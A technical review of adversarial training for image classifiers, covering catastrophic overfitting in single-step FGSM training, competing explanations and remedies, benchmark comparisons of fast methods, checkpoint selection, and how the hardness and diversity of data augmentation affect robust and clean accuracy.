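Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named a sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through FGSM training, a network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists FGSM. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

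Later measurements show the collapse in more detail. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and the same budget. Accuracy under PGD-10, which is PGD with ten steps, fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Two successive copies showed most of the collapse:

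| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 would mean the two attacks pointed the same way, and 0 means their directions had become unrelated. Someone who monitored only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have thought the network was improving. Even testing with a weak multi-step attack would have been misleading, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

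The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which gave a brief warning. About 16% of the pictures that had resisted PGD lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median picture, and in most of these the correct label had only a small lead in score. The order in which pictures lost their robustness had a correlation of 0.48 with the order in a second run, so it depended partly on the pictures themselves.

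### Competing explanations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to local non-linearity of the loss. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and it dropped sharply when robustness collapsed. They also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter was enough to make the loss highly non-linear.

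Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) add in *SORA* that a collapsed network fits one size of perturbation. They took a network trained at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although smaller perturbations should be easier to resist. Kurakin and colleagues saw a related problem in 2016, when networks trained with perturbations of a fixed size became robust only to that size. To avoid this, they drew a new size at random for each picture.

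These findings describe the loss surface after the collapse, but they do not explain why training moves the weights there. Pan's answer is that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. To test this, Pan mixed the weights from around the time of the collapse with a running average of earlier weights. This kind of weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network and updates it after every batch:

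new average = 0.9995 × old average + 0.0005 × current weights

The last 100 batches contribute only about 5% of the averaged weights, so the average changes slowly. When the current weights collapsed, the averaged network still had 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM perturbations at each step. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the path, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. If the training loss is nearly flat in that direction, its gradient cannot push the weights back.

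Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with the average when PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

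The evidence that resets prevent collapse is still thin. Pan added them to a single-step method that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed pictures. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with resets enabled. However, resets occurred in only one of those last four runs. One of the two random seeds that had collapsed therefore survived without any reset, so chance explains part of the improvement. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

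Resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where they gave 38.34% under AutoAttack, about the same as weight averaging alone. Pan attributes this to drift that has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. Random drift along a flat direction therefore cannot fully explain the collapse of plain FGSM training, which is where Pan measured the drift.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suggest a possible cause of the collapse by comparing it to a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures. The network then behaves normally until the trigger appears, when it gives the label the attacker chose. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, and that the collapsed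 network uses it as a shortcut to the correct label. This would extend the idea of label leaking to explain the collapse.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, and a version of FGSM that starts from a random point. By the end of ordinary training, the network classified 76.62% of pictures correctly under FGSM and none under PGD-10. When they added a penalty on patterns shared by perturbations of the same class, final accuracy under PGD-10 was 33.99%. Training on clean pictures for one epoch after a collapse restored stable training in all three runs, although they warn that the collapse tends to recur. Collapsed networks had unusually large weights, and penalising these gave an accuracy of 36.21%.

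The evidence for the triggers themselves is less clear. Before the collapse, the perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart, but afterwards they overlapped almost completely. If each class had acquired its own trigger, the perturbations should have become easier to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers are only a small part of the perturbations. Their penalty could also prevent the collapse in another way, such as by keeping the loss smoother.

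The backdoor and drift accounts differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. A shortcut to the label should lower it considerably, and the jump in accuracy under FGSM from 43.5% to 86.7% suggests that it does. Pan found no improvement at the collapsed end of the path. Pan's label smoothing, which spreads 40% of each label's probability over the classes, may explain part of the difference. If the spread covers all ten classes, even perfect predictions have a loss of about 1.44, so a real improvement would look small as a percentage. Local non-linearity is compatible with both accounts and has the most direct support, because the attack directions begin to diverge before robustness collapses.

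### Random starts and larger noise

Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point could prevent the collapse. Their method first changes each pixel by a random amount within the budget, then takes one FGSM step from there and clips the result to the budget. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a strong version of PGD that used 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
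|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The random start with a step of 10/255 took 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 minutes for PGD.

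Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with a version of PGD training that changed every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so smaller changes were evidently not necessary.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller, which keeps it in a region where the straight-line approximation is more accurate. With a step of size α, the average squared change per pixel is

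ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

For α = 1.25ε this is 0.79ε², so a typical pixel changes by about 0.89ε, or 7/255 instead of 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255. When they stopped training before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts and well above the 36.35% with a step of 8/255. The formula also fits the failure at 16/255, because a step of 2ε moves every pixel to the edge of its range and the random start no longer makes the perturbation smaller. Random starts only postpone the problem, since training with the recommended step worked up to a budget of 9/255 and collapsed at 10/255.

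N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), uses more noise, drawn from a range that can be wider than the budget. It treats the noisy picture as an augmented training picture and takes the FGSM step from there. It also leaves out the clipping, so its perturbations can be larger than those of plain FGSM. Smaller perturbations are therefore not the only way to prevent the collapse.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) attributes the benefit of training on noisy pictures to local linearity. Such training makes a network's outputs and gradients less sensitive to small random changes, and FGSM needs stable gradients. Cutout did not increase local linearity, nor did Mixup or CutMix, which combine two training pictures. An alteration can therefore improve clean accuracy without making FGSM a more reliable attack.

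### Gradient alignment and consistent outputs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, encourages linearity directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the cosine falls between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random nearby point. In their tests, this prevented the collapse even with large budgets. But when Zhao and colleagues tested GradAlign at 16/255, training collapsed in all three runs, so the method's success seems to depend on the training setup. GradAlign is also slow because it requires calculating how the gradients change with the weights.

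Other methods penalise differences between the outputs for a clean picture and its perturbed copy. Guided adversarial training (GAT), from *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), uses the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. It also includes this distance in the attack, which gives the single step a more reliable direction.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, derive a similar penalty from the cross-entropy loss. Let z be the network's scores for the clean picture, z′ its scores for the perturbed one, and G the slope of the loss with respect to the scores at z. Then

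loss(z′) ≤ loss(z) + G·(z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The first term is the clean loss, and the second estimates how much the perturbation raises it. The last term, a quarter of the sum of the squared changes in the scores, bounds the error of that estimate, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is never more than ½. Training on the right-hand side therefore lowers an upper bound on the perturbed loss. The squared term grows when the scores change in either direction, so it also discourages large score changes that make the picture easier to classify, as in label leaking.

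These penalties still depend on the perturbation that the single step finds, and a network can have similar outputs at both ends of the step but very different ones in between. That may be why Pan's method collapsed in half of its unprotected runs despite using two such penalties.

### Second-order steps

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the size of the step to the curvature of the loss. Adversarial training already computes one gradient to make the perturbation and another to update the weights. Extending the second calculation back to the pixels gives the gradient g′ at the perturbed picture at almost no extra cost. SORA compares it with the gradient g at the starting point:

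v = sign(g)·g′ ÷ ‖g‖₁

largest step = 0.02 ÷ (1 − v), but never more than 2ε

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal, v is 1 and the largest step is at its maximum, which is 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. If every slope has halved by the end of the step, v is 0.5 and the largest step is about 10/255. If the slopes have fallen to zero, the largest step is about 5/255. SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches, starts from a random point, and draws each pixel's step separately, between zero and the largest step.

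On CIFAR-10, the program almost always chose the maximum, so the adjustment made little difference. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.90%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.56%, N-FGSM 15.52% and plain FGSM zero. Teymourian and colleagues used fixed settings for each method, which could have disadvantaged the other methods, but they report that they searched for better settings and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

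They stress the value of varied perturbations, but their test gives more support to adapting the step. Removing the random step for each pixel barely changed accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST, from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adjustment for curvature reduced it to 17.23%.

### The FastAT Benchmark

It is hard to compare these methods using their original papers, which differ in network design, training length and data. In April 2026, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than 20 methods under the same conditions. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255, 100 epochs, no additional data, and three runs per method. Selected results were as follows:

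| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 2,876 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

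LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs across a whole batch. Both came within half a point of PGD with weight averaging, which took 2.4 times as long to train as NuAT, 2.7 times as long as LIET and 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM.

PGD's robust accuracy without averaging, 44.33%, is a poor basis for comparison because Pan and Yao used averaging for the single-step methods. Many of those methods would look better than PGD, but much of their lead comes from averaging, which alone added about 6 points to PGD's robust accuracy.

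Methods that worked on CIFAR-10 did not always work on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, LIET reached 26.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD with averaging reached 26.90%, but NuAT fell to 14.41%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET reached 19.88% in less than half the time PGD took to reach 19.77%, while NuAT reached only 10.20%.

### How checkpoint selection hides the collapse

Plain FGSM's score of 37.28% comes from a network chosen during training, so it doesn't contradict the reports of zero robustness. After each epoch, Pan and Yao measured accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images and kept the version with the highest score. If a network collapses at epoch 20 of 100, this procedure selects a version from before the collapse or one that weight averaging has protected. Plain FGSM's clean accuracy was the lowest of all the methods on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if the selected network had trained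 for only a short time. Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern when they stopped plain FGSM early.

Zhao and colleagues report both the best and the final versions of their random-start FGSM network at 16/255:

| Version | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under PGD-10 | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 12.63% |
| Final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Someone who tested only with FGSM would choose the final version of the model. Choosing the better version requires testing with a multi-step attack after every epoch, so the benchmark's figure for plain FGSM measures what the method can achieve when PGD is used to select the version.

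Even that safeguard can fail. In the benchmark, the ELLE method averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Those figures would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, although each network tested had the highest PGD-10 accuracy in its run. Pan describes a similar case in which accuracy stayed at about 59% on the validation images under PGD-10 but fell to 25.6% on the test images under 50-step PGD.

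## How hard and how varied the examples should be

An alteration can make pictures harder, give the network more versions of them, or do both. Covering the same 16-by-16 square in every CIFAR-10 picture gives each picture one altered version, while letting a square of that size move anywhere inside the picture allows 289. Most methods change both hardness and variety, so it is hard to tell which one caused a gain in accuracy.

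### Measuring hardness and diversity

The hardness of an augmentation is how far it lowers the accuracy of a fixed network when a program applies it to test pictures. For ordinary training, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measure this with affinity, using a network trained on unaltered pictures:

affinity = accuracy on altered validation pictures − accuracy on the originals

If the network classifies 90% of the originals correctly but only 75% of the rotated copies, rotation has an affinity of −15 points. A more negative affinity means the alteration makes images harder for the network to classify.

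Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, adapted the idea to robust accuracy and used a ratio instead of a difference:

hardness = robust accuracy on original test pictures ÷ robust accuracy on altered test pictures

Here the fixed network was trained adversarially without augmentation. The program alters each test picture and then attacks it with 50 steps of PGD. Suppose that under attack the network classifies 48% of the original pictures correctly, but only 32% of the pictures with a patch over them. The patch has a hardness of 48 ÷ 32 = 1.5. A larger patch that lowers accuracy to 16% has a hardness of 3, and an alteration that doesn't change accuracy has a hardness of 1.

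Neither measure accounts for whether the label still fits the image. A completely blank image would rate as extremely hard on both, although a network could learn nothing useful from it.

The diversity of an augmentation is how many different altered versions of a picture it can produce. Mirroring and pad-and-crop together give 2 × 81 = 162 equally likely versions. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues considered measuring diversity by entropy, which for equally likely versions is the logarithm of their number, here about 7.3 bits. Entropy is awkward to use for alterations that vary continuously, such as rotation by any angle, so they mainly used the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation. They reasoned that varied pictures are harder to fit, and found that this loss correlated well with entropy.

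However, training loss also rises when an alteration destroys information, even if it does so the same way every time. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that maximizing training loss without other limits would mean erasing everything in the pictures. Their measure therefore does not fully separate diversity from hardness.

### Ordinary training needs new versions

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained networks with 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted test accuracy. Among augmentations with similar diversity, the milder ones did better, and among those with similar affinity, the more diverse ones generally did. On CIFAR-10, two quite hard alterations, rotating half the pictures by 45 degrees and 16-pixel Cutout, each had an affinity below −15 points but raised test accuracy by more than 2 points.

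Another experiment altered each CIFAR-10 picture once before training and reused that copy throughout. The alterations were the same as before, but the network saw no more distinct pictures than in ordinary training. Almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than unaltered pictures. A few versions of cropping gave a gain, but one smaller than the standard error. Making pictures harder was evidently not enough to improve accuracy without a supply of new versions.

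The best hardness can also change during training. Turning every picture upside down throughout training reduced accuracy on upright test pictures by almost 50%. Turning them upside down for only the first third of training, then switching to normal pictures, gave a final accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training.

### Hard positives

Adversarial perturbations can vary in direction and size as well. FGSM gives one direction for each picture, and Rozsa and colleagues wanted more. They called their pictures hard positives, meaning difficult examples of the correct class, by analogy with the hard negatives of object detection. Their method works as follows:

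1. Choose a wrong label as the target. Set a high score for the target, a negative score for the correct label, and zero for the rest.
2. Work backwards through the network from these scores to the pixels. This gives a direction that makes the picture more like the target class and less like its own.
3. Move the picture in that direction until the network misclassifies it.
4. Increase the perturbation by a further 5%.

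MNIST has nine wrong labels for each digit, so one digit can produce up to nine different hard positives. The researchers tested several kinds of altered digits on LeNet, a small convolutional network:

| Altered training digits | Error on ordinary test digits | Error on held-out adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937% | 64.21% |
| FGSM | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| One million random distortions | 0.697% | 48.35% |
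| Nine directions, up to misclassification | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| Nine directions, 5% further | 0.673% | 14.85% |

The random distortions, only about 2.2% of which fooled the original networks, were nearly as good as hard positives for accuracy on ordinary digits but gave much less protection against adversarial ones. Going 5% past the point of misclassification helped mainly on adversarial digits. On ordinary digits, it prevented one mistake in 10,000 digits, far less than the variation between runs. When Rozsa and colleagues grouped the training pictures by similarity to the originals, those of intermediate similarity gave better results than the most or least similar ones.

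The experiment does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the sets with nine directions per digit were also much larger. They had about 340,000 pictures, while a set with one direction per digit, taken from the raw gradient, had 37,663 and gave errors of 0.697% and 29.61%. The networks trained on adversarial digits also had 20,000 more training steps after the original 10,000, and no network was trained for the same extra steps on ordinary digits for comparison. Longer training may therefore explain part of the drop in error from 0.937%. The last column mostly measures same-perturbation robustness, because 12 of the 14 kinds of held-out perturbation came from the researchers' own method.

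### Robust overfitting

PGD training usually avoids the sudden collapse of FGSM training, but it can lead to a slower decline called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test pictures while it keeps rising on training pictures. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) report in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that the decline starts shortly after the learning rate is lowered, and that clean accuracy continues to improve. Li and Spratling trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, mirroring and pad-and-crop. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from a peak of 48.21% to 42.46% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 82.50% to 83.99%.

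The standard remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that is most robust on validation images. An augmentation method that only slows the decline in robustness has no practical value if the early-stopped network is still more robust.

More data can prevent robust overfitting, which disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 pictures from outside CIFAR-10. Augmentation also supplies new pictures, but the first attempts to use it against robust overfitting mostly failed.

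### Seven levels of hardness

Li and Spratling tested hardness and diversity separately to find the reason. They chose 12 alterations, including rotation, shearing, shifts, brightness changes, Cutout and a new kind of cropping, and adjusted the strength of each to give up to seven levels of hardness, from 1.04 to 3.12. The fixed network's robust accuracy fell from 46.93% to about 45% at the lowest level and to about 15% at the highest. This range corresponded to rotations of 3 to 31 degrees and square patches 3 to 18 pixels wide.

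They then trained a narrow 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD, altering half of the pictures, and averaged the results of five runs. To control diversity, they used a single strength in each run and kept the patch and the crop in positions drawn once at the start of training.

Robust overfitting generally became milder as hardness increased. Accuracy at the end of training went through roughly three phases:

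1. Clean and robust accuracy both rise.
2. Clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy continues to rise.
3. Both fall, even though robust overfitting is still shrinking.

Li and Spratling explain the phases by the network's capacity, meaning how complicated a set of pictures it can fit. Adversarial training already uses up capacity, because the network must keep its loss low all around each picture. While the network can still fit the harder pictures, they improve both clean and robust accuracy. When it no longer can, clean accuracy falls, but robust accuracy still rises because the reduction in overfitting outweighs the harm. Eventually the network misclassifies so many unperturbed pictures that robust accuracy falls too, since a picture must be classified correctly without an attack to count as robust.

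The evidence is strongest for the second phase. The first phase appeared only for some alterations, such as the new cropping at its two mildest levels. The evidence for the third comes from a separate experiment with combinations of alterations, in which diversity increased along with hardness. Li and Spratling argue that diversity cannot have caused the decline because it improved accuracy in their other tests.

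Colour changes and shifts did not follow the pattern. Removing nearly all colour made the test pictures harder, but training on such pictures worked no better than training without augmentation. Stronger shifts had no consistent effect, perhaps because most CIFAR-10 objects are near the centre and a shift mainly removes background. Li and Spratling see these exceptions as a flaw in the hardness ratio, which measures the effect on a trained network rather than how hard the pictures are to learn.

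How hard the examples should be also depends on the network. The table gives final accuracy for the narrow network and the much larger ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. AutoAugment is a set of combined alterations that a search program chose for ordinary training. Here AutoAugment and TrivialAugment both include 16-pixel Cutout, and every row includes mirroring and pad-and-crop.

| Augmentation | Narrow network, clean | Narrow network, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack |
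|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and pad-and-crop only | 78.96% | 43.84% | 83.99% | 42.46% |
| Cutout, best size | 78.41% | 44.43% | 84.14% | 47.75% |
| AutoAugment | 74.93% | 43.28% | 84.04% | 48.71% |
| TrivialAugment | 73.37% | 41.92% | 82.26% | 48.62% |

AutoAugment was too hard for the narrow network and lowered both of its scores, but it raised ResNet-18's final robust accuracy by more than 6 points. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide for the narrow network and 20 for ResNet-18. Using a single setting for all networks can therefore make a useful augmentation look harmful.

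### Fixed positions and Cropshift

Li and Spratling tested diversity by comparing the fixed patch and crop with movable versions. At almost every level of hardness, changing the position raised clean and robust accuracy and greatly reduced robust overfitting. With a fixed position, the network trains on only two versions of each picture, the original and one altered copy, and it can probably memorise both. A movable 4-by-4 patch can take 29 × 29 = 841 positions inside the picture. Moving the patch also changes which parts of an object are missing, so the network cannot always use the same region to recognise the object.

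Two experiments tested other kinds of diversity. In the first, the program picked an alteration at random from a pool of up to ten with similar hardness. Larger pools gave higher clean and robust accuracy, especially when the alterations were harder. The second varied the strength of a single alteration while keeping its average strength the same. This raised clean accuracy for almost all the alterations, but clearly improved robust accuracy only for patches, crops and rotation.

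The new cropping method, Cropshift, produces more varied images than pad-and-crop. It removes a set total number of rows and columns, splits them at random among the four sides, and places what remains at a random position on a black background. With a total of 8, it might remove three columns and five rows from a 32-by-32 picture and then move the remaining 29-by-27 rectangle. In pad-and-crop, the part removed determines the new position, so cutting columns from the left always pushes the rest against the left edge. Cropshift chooses the part to remove and the new position separately, which allows hundreds of combinations for a 29-by-27 rectangle alone.

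Cropshift also gives finer control over hardness. With a total of 8, it always removes 23% to 25% of the picture, whereas pad-and-crop can remove between 0% and 23%.

Li and Spratling combined Cropshift with mirroring, changes of colour or shape, and Random Erasing in a method called IDBH, and searched for the best strengths and probabilities. ResNet-18's best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.21% to 50.74%, and its final accuracy rose from 42.46% to 49.99%. When they replaced Cropshift with pad-and-crop, the final accuracy was 49.25%, so Cropshift accounts for only a small part of the gain. They chose the best version of each network by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which may slightly inflate the "best" figures for every method.

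### The dispute over augmentation in adversarial training

Rebuffi and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which more elaborate augmentation failed to make adversarially trained networks more robust. Methods such as Cutout and MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels, reduced robust overfitting but did not beat pad-and-crop with early stopping.

Rebuffi and colleagues got a different result by adding weight averaging. Their best method was CutMix, which pastes a patch from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Without averaging, CutMix slightly lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, from 53.66% with pad-and-crop to about 52.5%. With averaging, pad-and-crop reached 54.44% and CutMix raised this to 57.50%.

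Their explanation is that weight averaging works like combining the predictions of several networks, which helps most when the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. They compared three versions of a network from a single CutMix run and found that the versions had similar robust accuracy. Out of 10,000 test pictures, each version failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. With pad-and-crop, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, so including them makes the average worse.

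The effect of CutMix also depended on network capacity. With averaging, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a very large network, WRN-70-16, from 57.17% to 60.07% and its clean accuracy from 86.02% to 87.25%. On ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%.

Li and Spratling's results show that weight averaging helps but is not essential. Without it, IDBH beat the early-stopped baseline by 2.5 points on ResNet-18, and Cutout with a well-chosen size beat it by about one point. They also found that an earlier claim for AutoAugment depended on a weak attack. AutoAugment's final network looked much more robust than the baseline under PGD, but under AutoAttack it scored 48.71%, only half a point above the early-stopped baseline.

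Other results for AutoAugment conflict. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) reports that it lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11% on ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WRN-34-10. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) reports that it raised robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 from 52.26% to 54.60%. This may be partly because the name is used inconsistently. Li and Spratling's version of AutoAugment includes Cutout, while Addepalli and colleagues describe theirs as AutoAugment followed by mirroring and pad-and-crop.

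Addepalli and colleagues explain the failures with a result from the theory of learning across different kinds of data:

error on test pictures ≤ error on altered pictures + difference between the two kinds of picture + lowest total error that one network can achieve on both

Augmentation can lower the first term by reducing overfitting, but it raises the second if the altered pictures are unlike the test pictures. The third term depends on capacity. Adversarial training makes this harder because the perturbations for altered pictures differ from those for the originals. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it describes how augmentation can fail but does not predict when it will.

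Their remedy uses two sets of normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network using their average and spread. They use one set for pictures with simple alterations and another for pictures with AutoAugment, and test with only the first. They report higher robust and clean accuracy on several datasets. AutoAugment's changes to colour, contrast and sharpness can evidently help if the network processes the two kinds of picture partly separately, although Rebuffi and colleagues had suggested that augmentations must preserve fine detail to improve robustness.

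*AROID* tunes hardness automatically. A second network chooses the alterations for each picture, and its training rewards a high value of

rise in loss caused by the attack − λ × rise in loss caused by the alteration

The first part favours images that are vulnerable to attack, and the second penalises alterations that confuse a fixed, pretrained network. A larger λ therefore gives milder alterations. A separate penalty stops the program from choosing the same few alterations too often. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 55.91% with WRN-34-10, compared with 55.29% for IDBH. For a vision transformer, the figures were 51.25% and 49.63%. The search took 9 hours on a GPU, compared with 412 hours for IDBH.

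Adjusting the choices to the network during training contributed little. When Li and colleagues reused choices learned in an earlier run of the same design, WRN-34-10 still reached 55.61%. The vision transformer reached 50.70% with choices learned on a ResNet-18, also better than with IDBH.

### Combinations without adversarial training

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that newer augmentations improve robustness only when combined with classical ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks with CutMix, Cutout, generated pictures, MixUp or a variant of MixUp that blends features inside the network. They tested each method alone and with the classical augmentations of rotation, colour changes and mirroring, altering between 10% and 100% of the pictures. Used alone, MixUp, its variant and CutMix made the networks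 much less robust than training without augmentation, and Cutout made them slightly less robust. Every combination with the classical augmentations made the networks more robust than training without augmentation.

Most of the robustness seems to have come from the classical alterations. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues rate the effect of these alterations on robustness as large when used alone. Adding Cutout left that rating unchanged, and adding any of the other four methods lowered it. These results do not contradict those of Rebuffi and colleagues, because Eghbal-zadeh's networks had ordinary rather than adversarial training. None of these networks was very robust. They misclassified at least half of the test pictures even when each pixel changed by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

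Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, combined hardness and diversity to protect networks against corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather. They built on AugMix, which makes three copies of a picture with random alterations, then blends the copies and the original in random proportions. AugMax still picks the alterations at random, but uses the gradient of the loss to find the proportions that make the blend hardest. The researchers compared several strategies on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18:

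| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| AugMix | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| PGD | 60.94% | 47.71% |
| AugMix and PGD pictures | 61.68% | 51.39% |
| Hardest strengths, random proportions | 72.36% | 56.89% |
| Hardest strengths and proportions | 56.61% | 38.65% |
| AugMax | 78.52% | 64.02% |

Choosing both the strengths and the proportions to raise the loss gave worse results than ordinary training. AugMix's random choices accounted for most of AugMax's gain. AugMax also used special normalisation layers. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods these layers on a different network, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures was 65.02% for AugMix and 66.35% for AugMax, so adding hardness to an already varied method raised accuracy by about 1.3 points.

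In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that combining varied augmentations can make networks robust even to adversarial attacks without adversarial training. They train a generator to produce perturbations that raise a classifier's loss, and give the classifier new random weights at every epoch so that the perturbations do not depend on one network. They then freeze the generator and use it as an ordinary augmentation. On CIFAR-10, Random Erasing with softened labels gave 19.18% accuracy under PGD attack. Adding AugMix raised this to 33.58%, and adding the generator as well raised it to 51.17%.

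Much of the apparent robustness depended on the labels. With the same RandAugment alterations, softening the labels raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.37% to 43.48%. Soft labels can cause gradient masking, and *The Power of Many* does not report results under AutoAttack, which would help detect it. The PGD test also looks weak, because a network trained with PGD scored 68.00% under PGD but only 48.95% under FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack.

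## Effects on accuracy for unmodified inputs

Training on adversarial examples usually lowers a network's accuracy on unmodified images, but has raised it in some experiments. The outcome depends on the amount of training data, the size of the perturbations and how the network handles adversarial and unmodified images.

### Gains with little data, losses with more

Adversarial training might be expected to improve accuracy on unmodified images because it can be viewed as data augmentation. A good classifier should ignore changes that are too small for people to notice, so training on the worst of these changes gives the network correct information about the task. It also exposes errors that random noise misses, and it implicitly penalizes steep gradients, which makes it harder for the network to fit accidental details. On this view, which *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras,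 Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes, adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation because the most confusing images should also be the most helpful.

Results on small, simple datasets support this, including the 2014 MNIST gains and the gains from hard positives. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of several datasets and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the gain shrank and then became a loss.

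The loss is large on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, give these figures:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, training pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, test pictures | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Under attack, test pictures | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The adversarially trained network also classified every training picture correctly under attack. It therefore had enough capacity to fit both unmodified and attacked pictures, and the 7.9-point drop in clean accuracy came from poorer generalisation.

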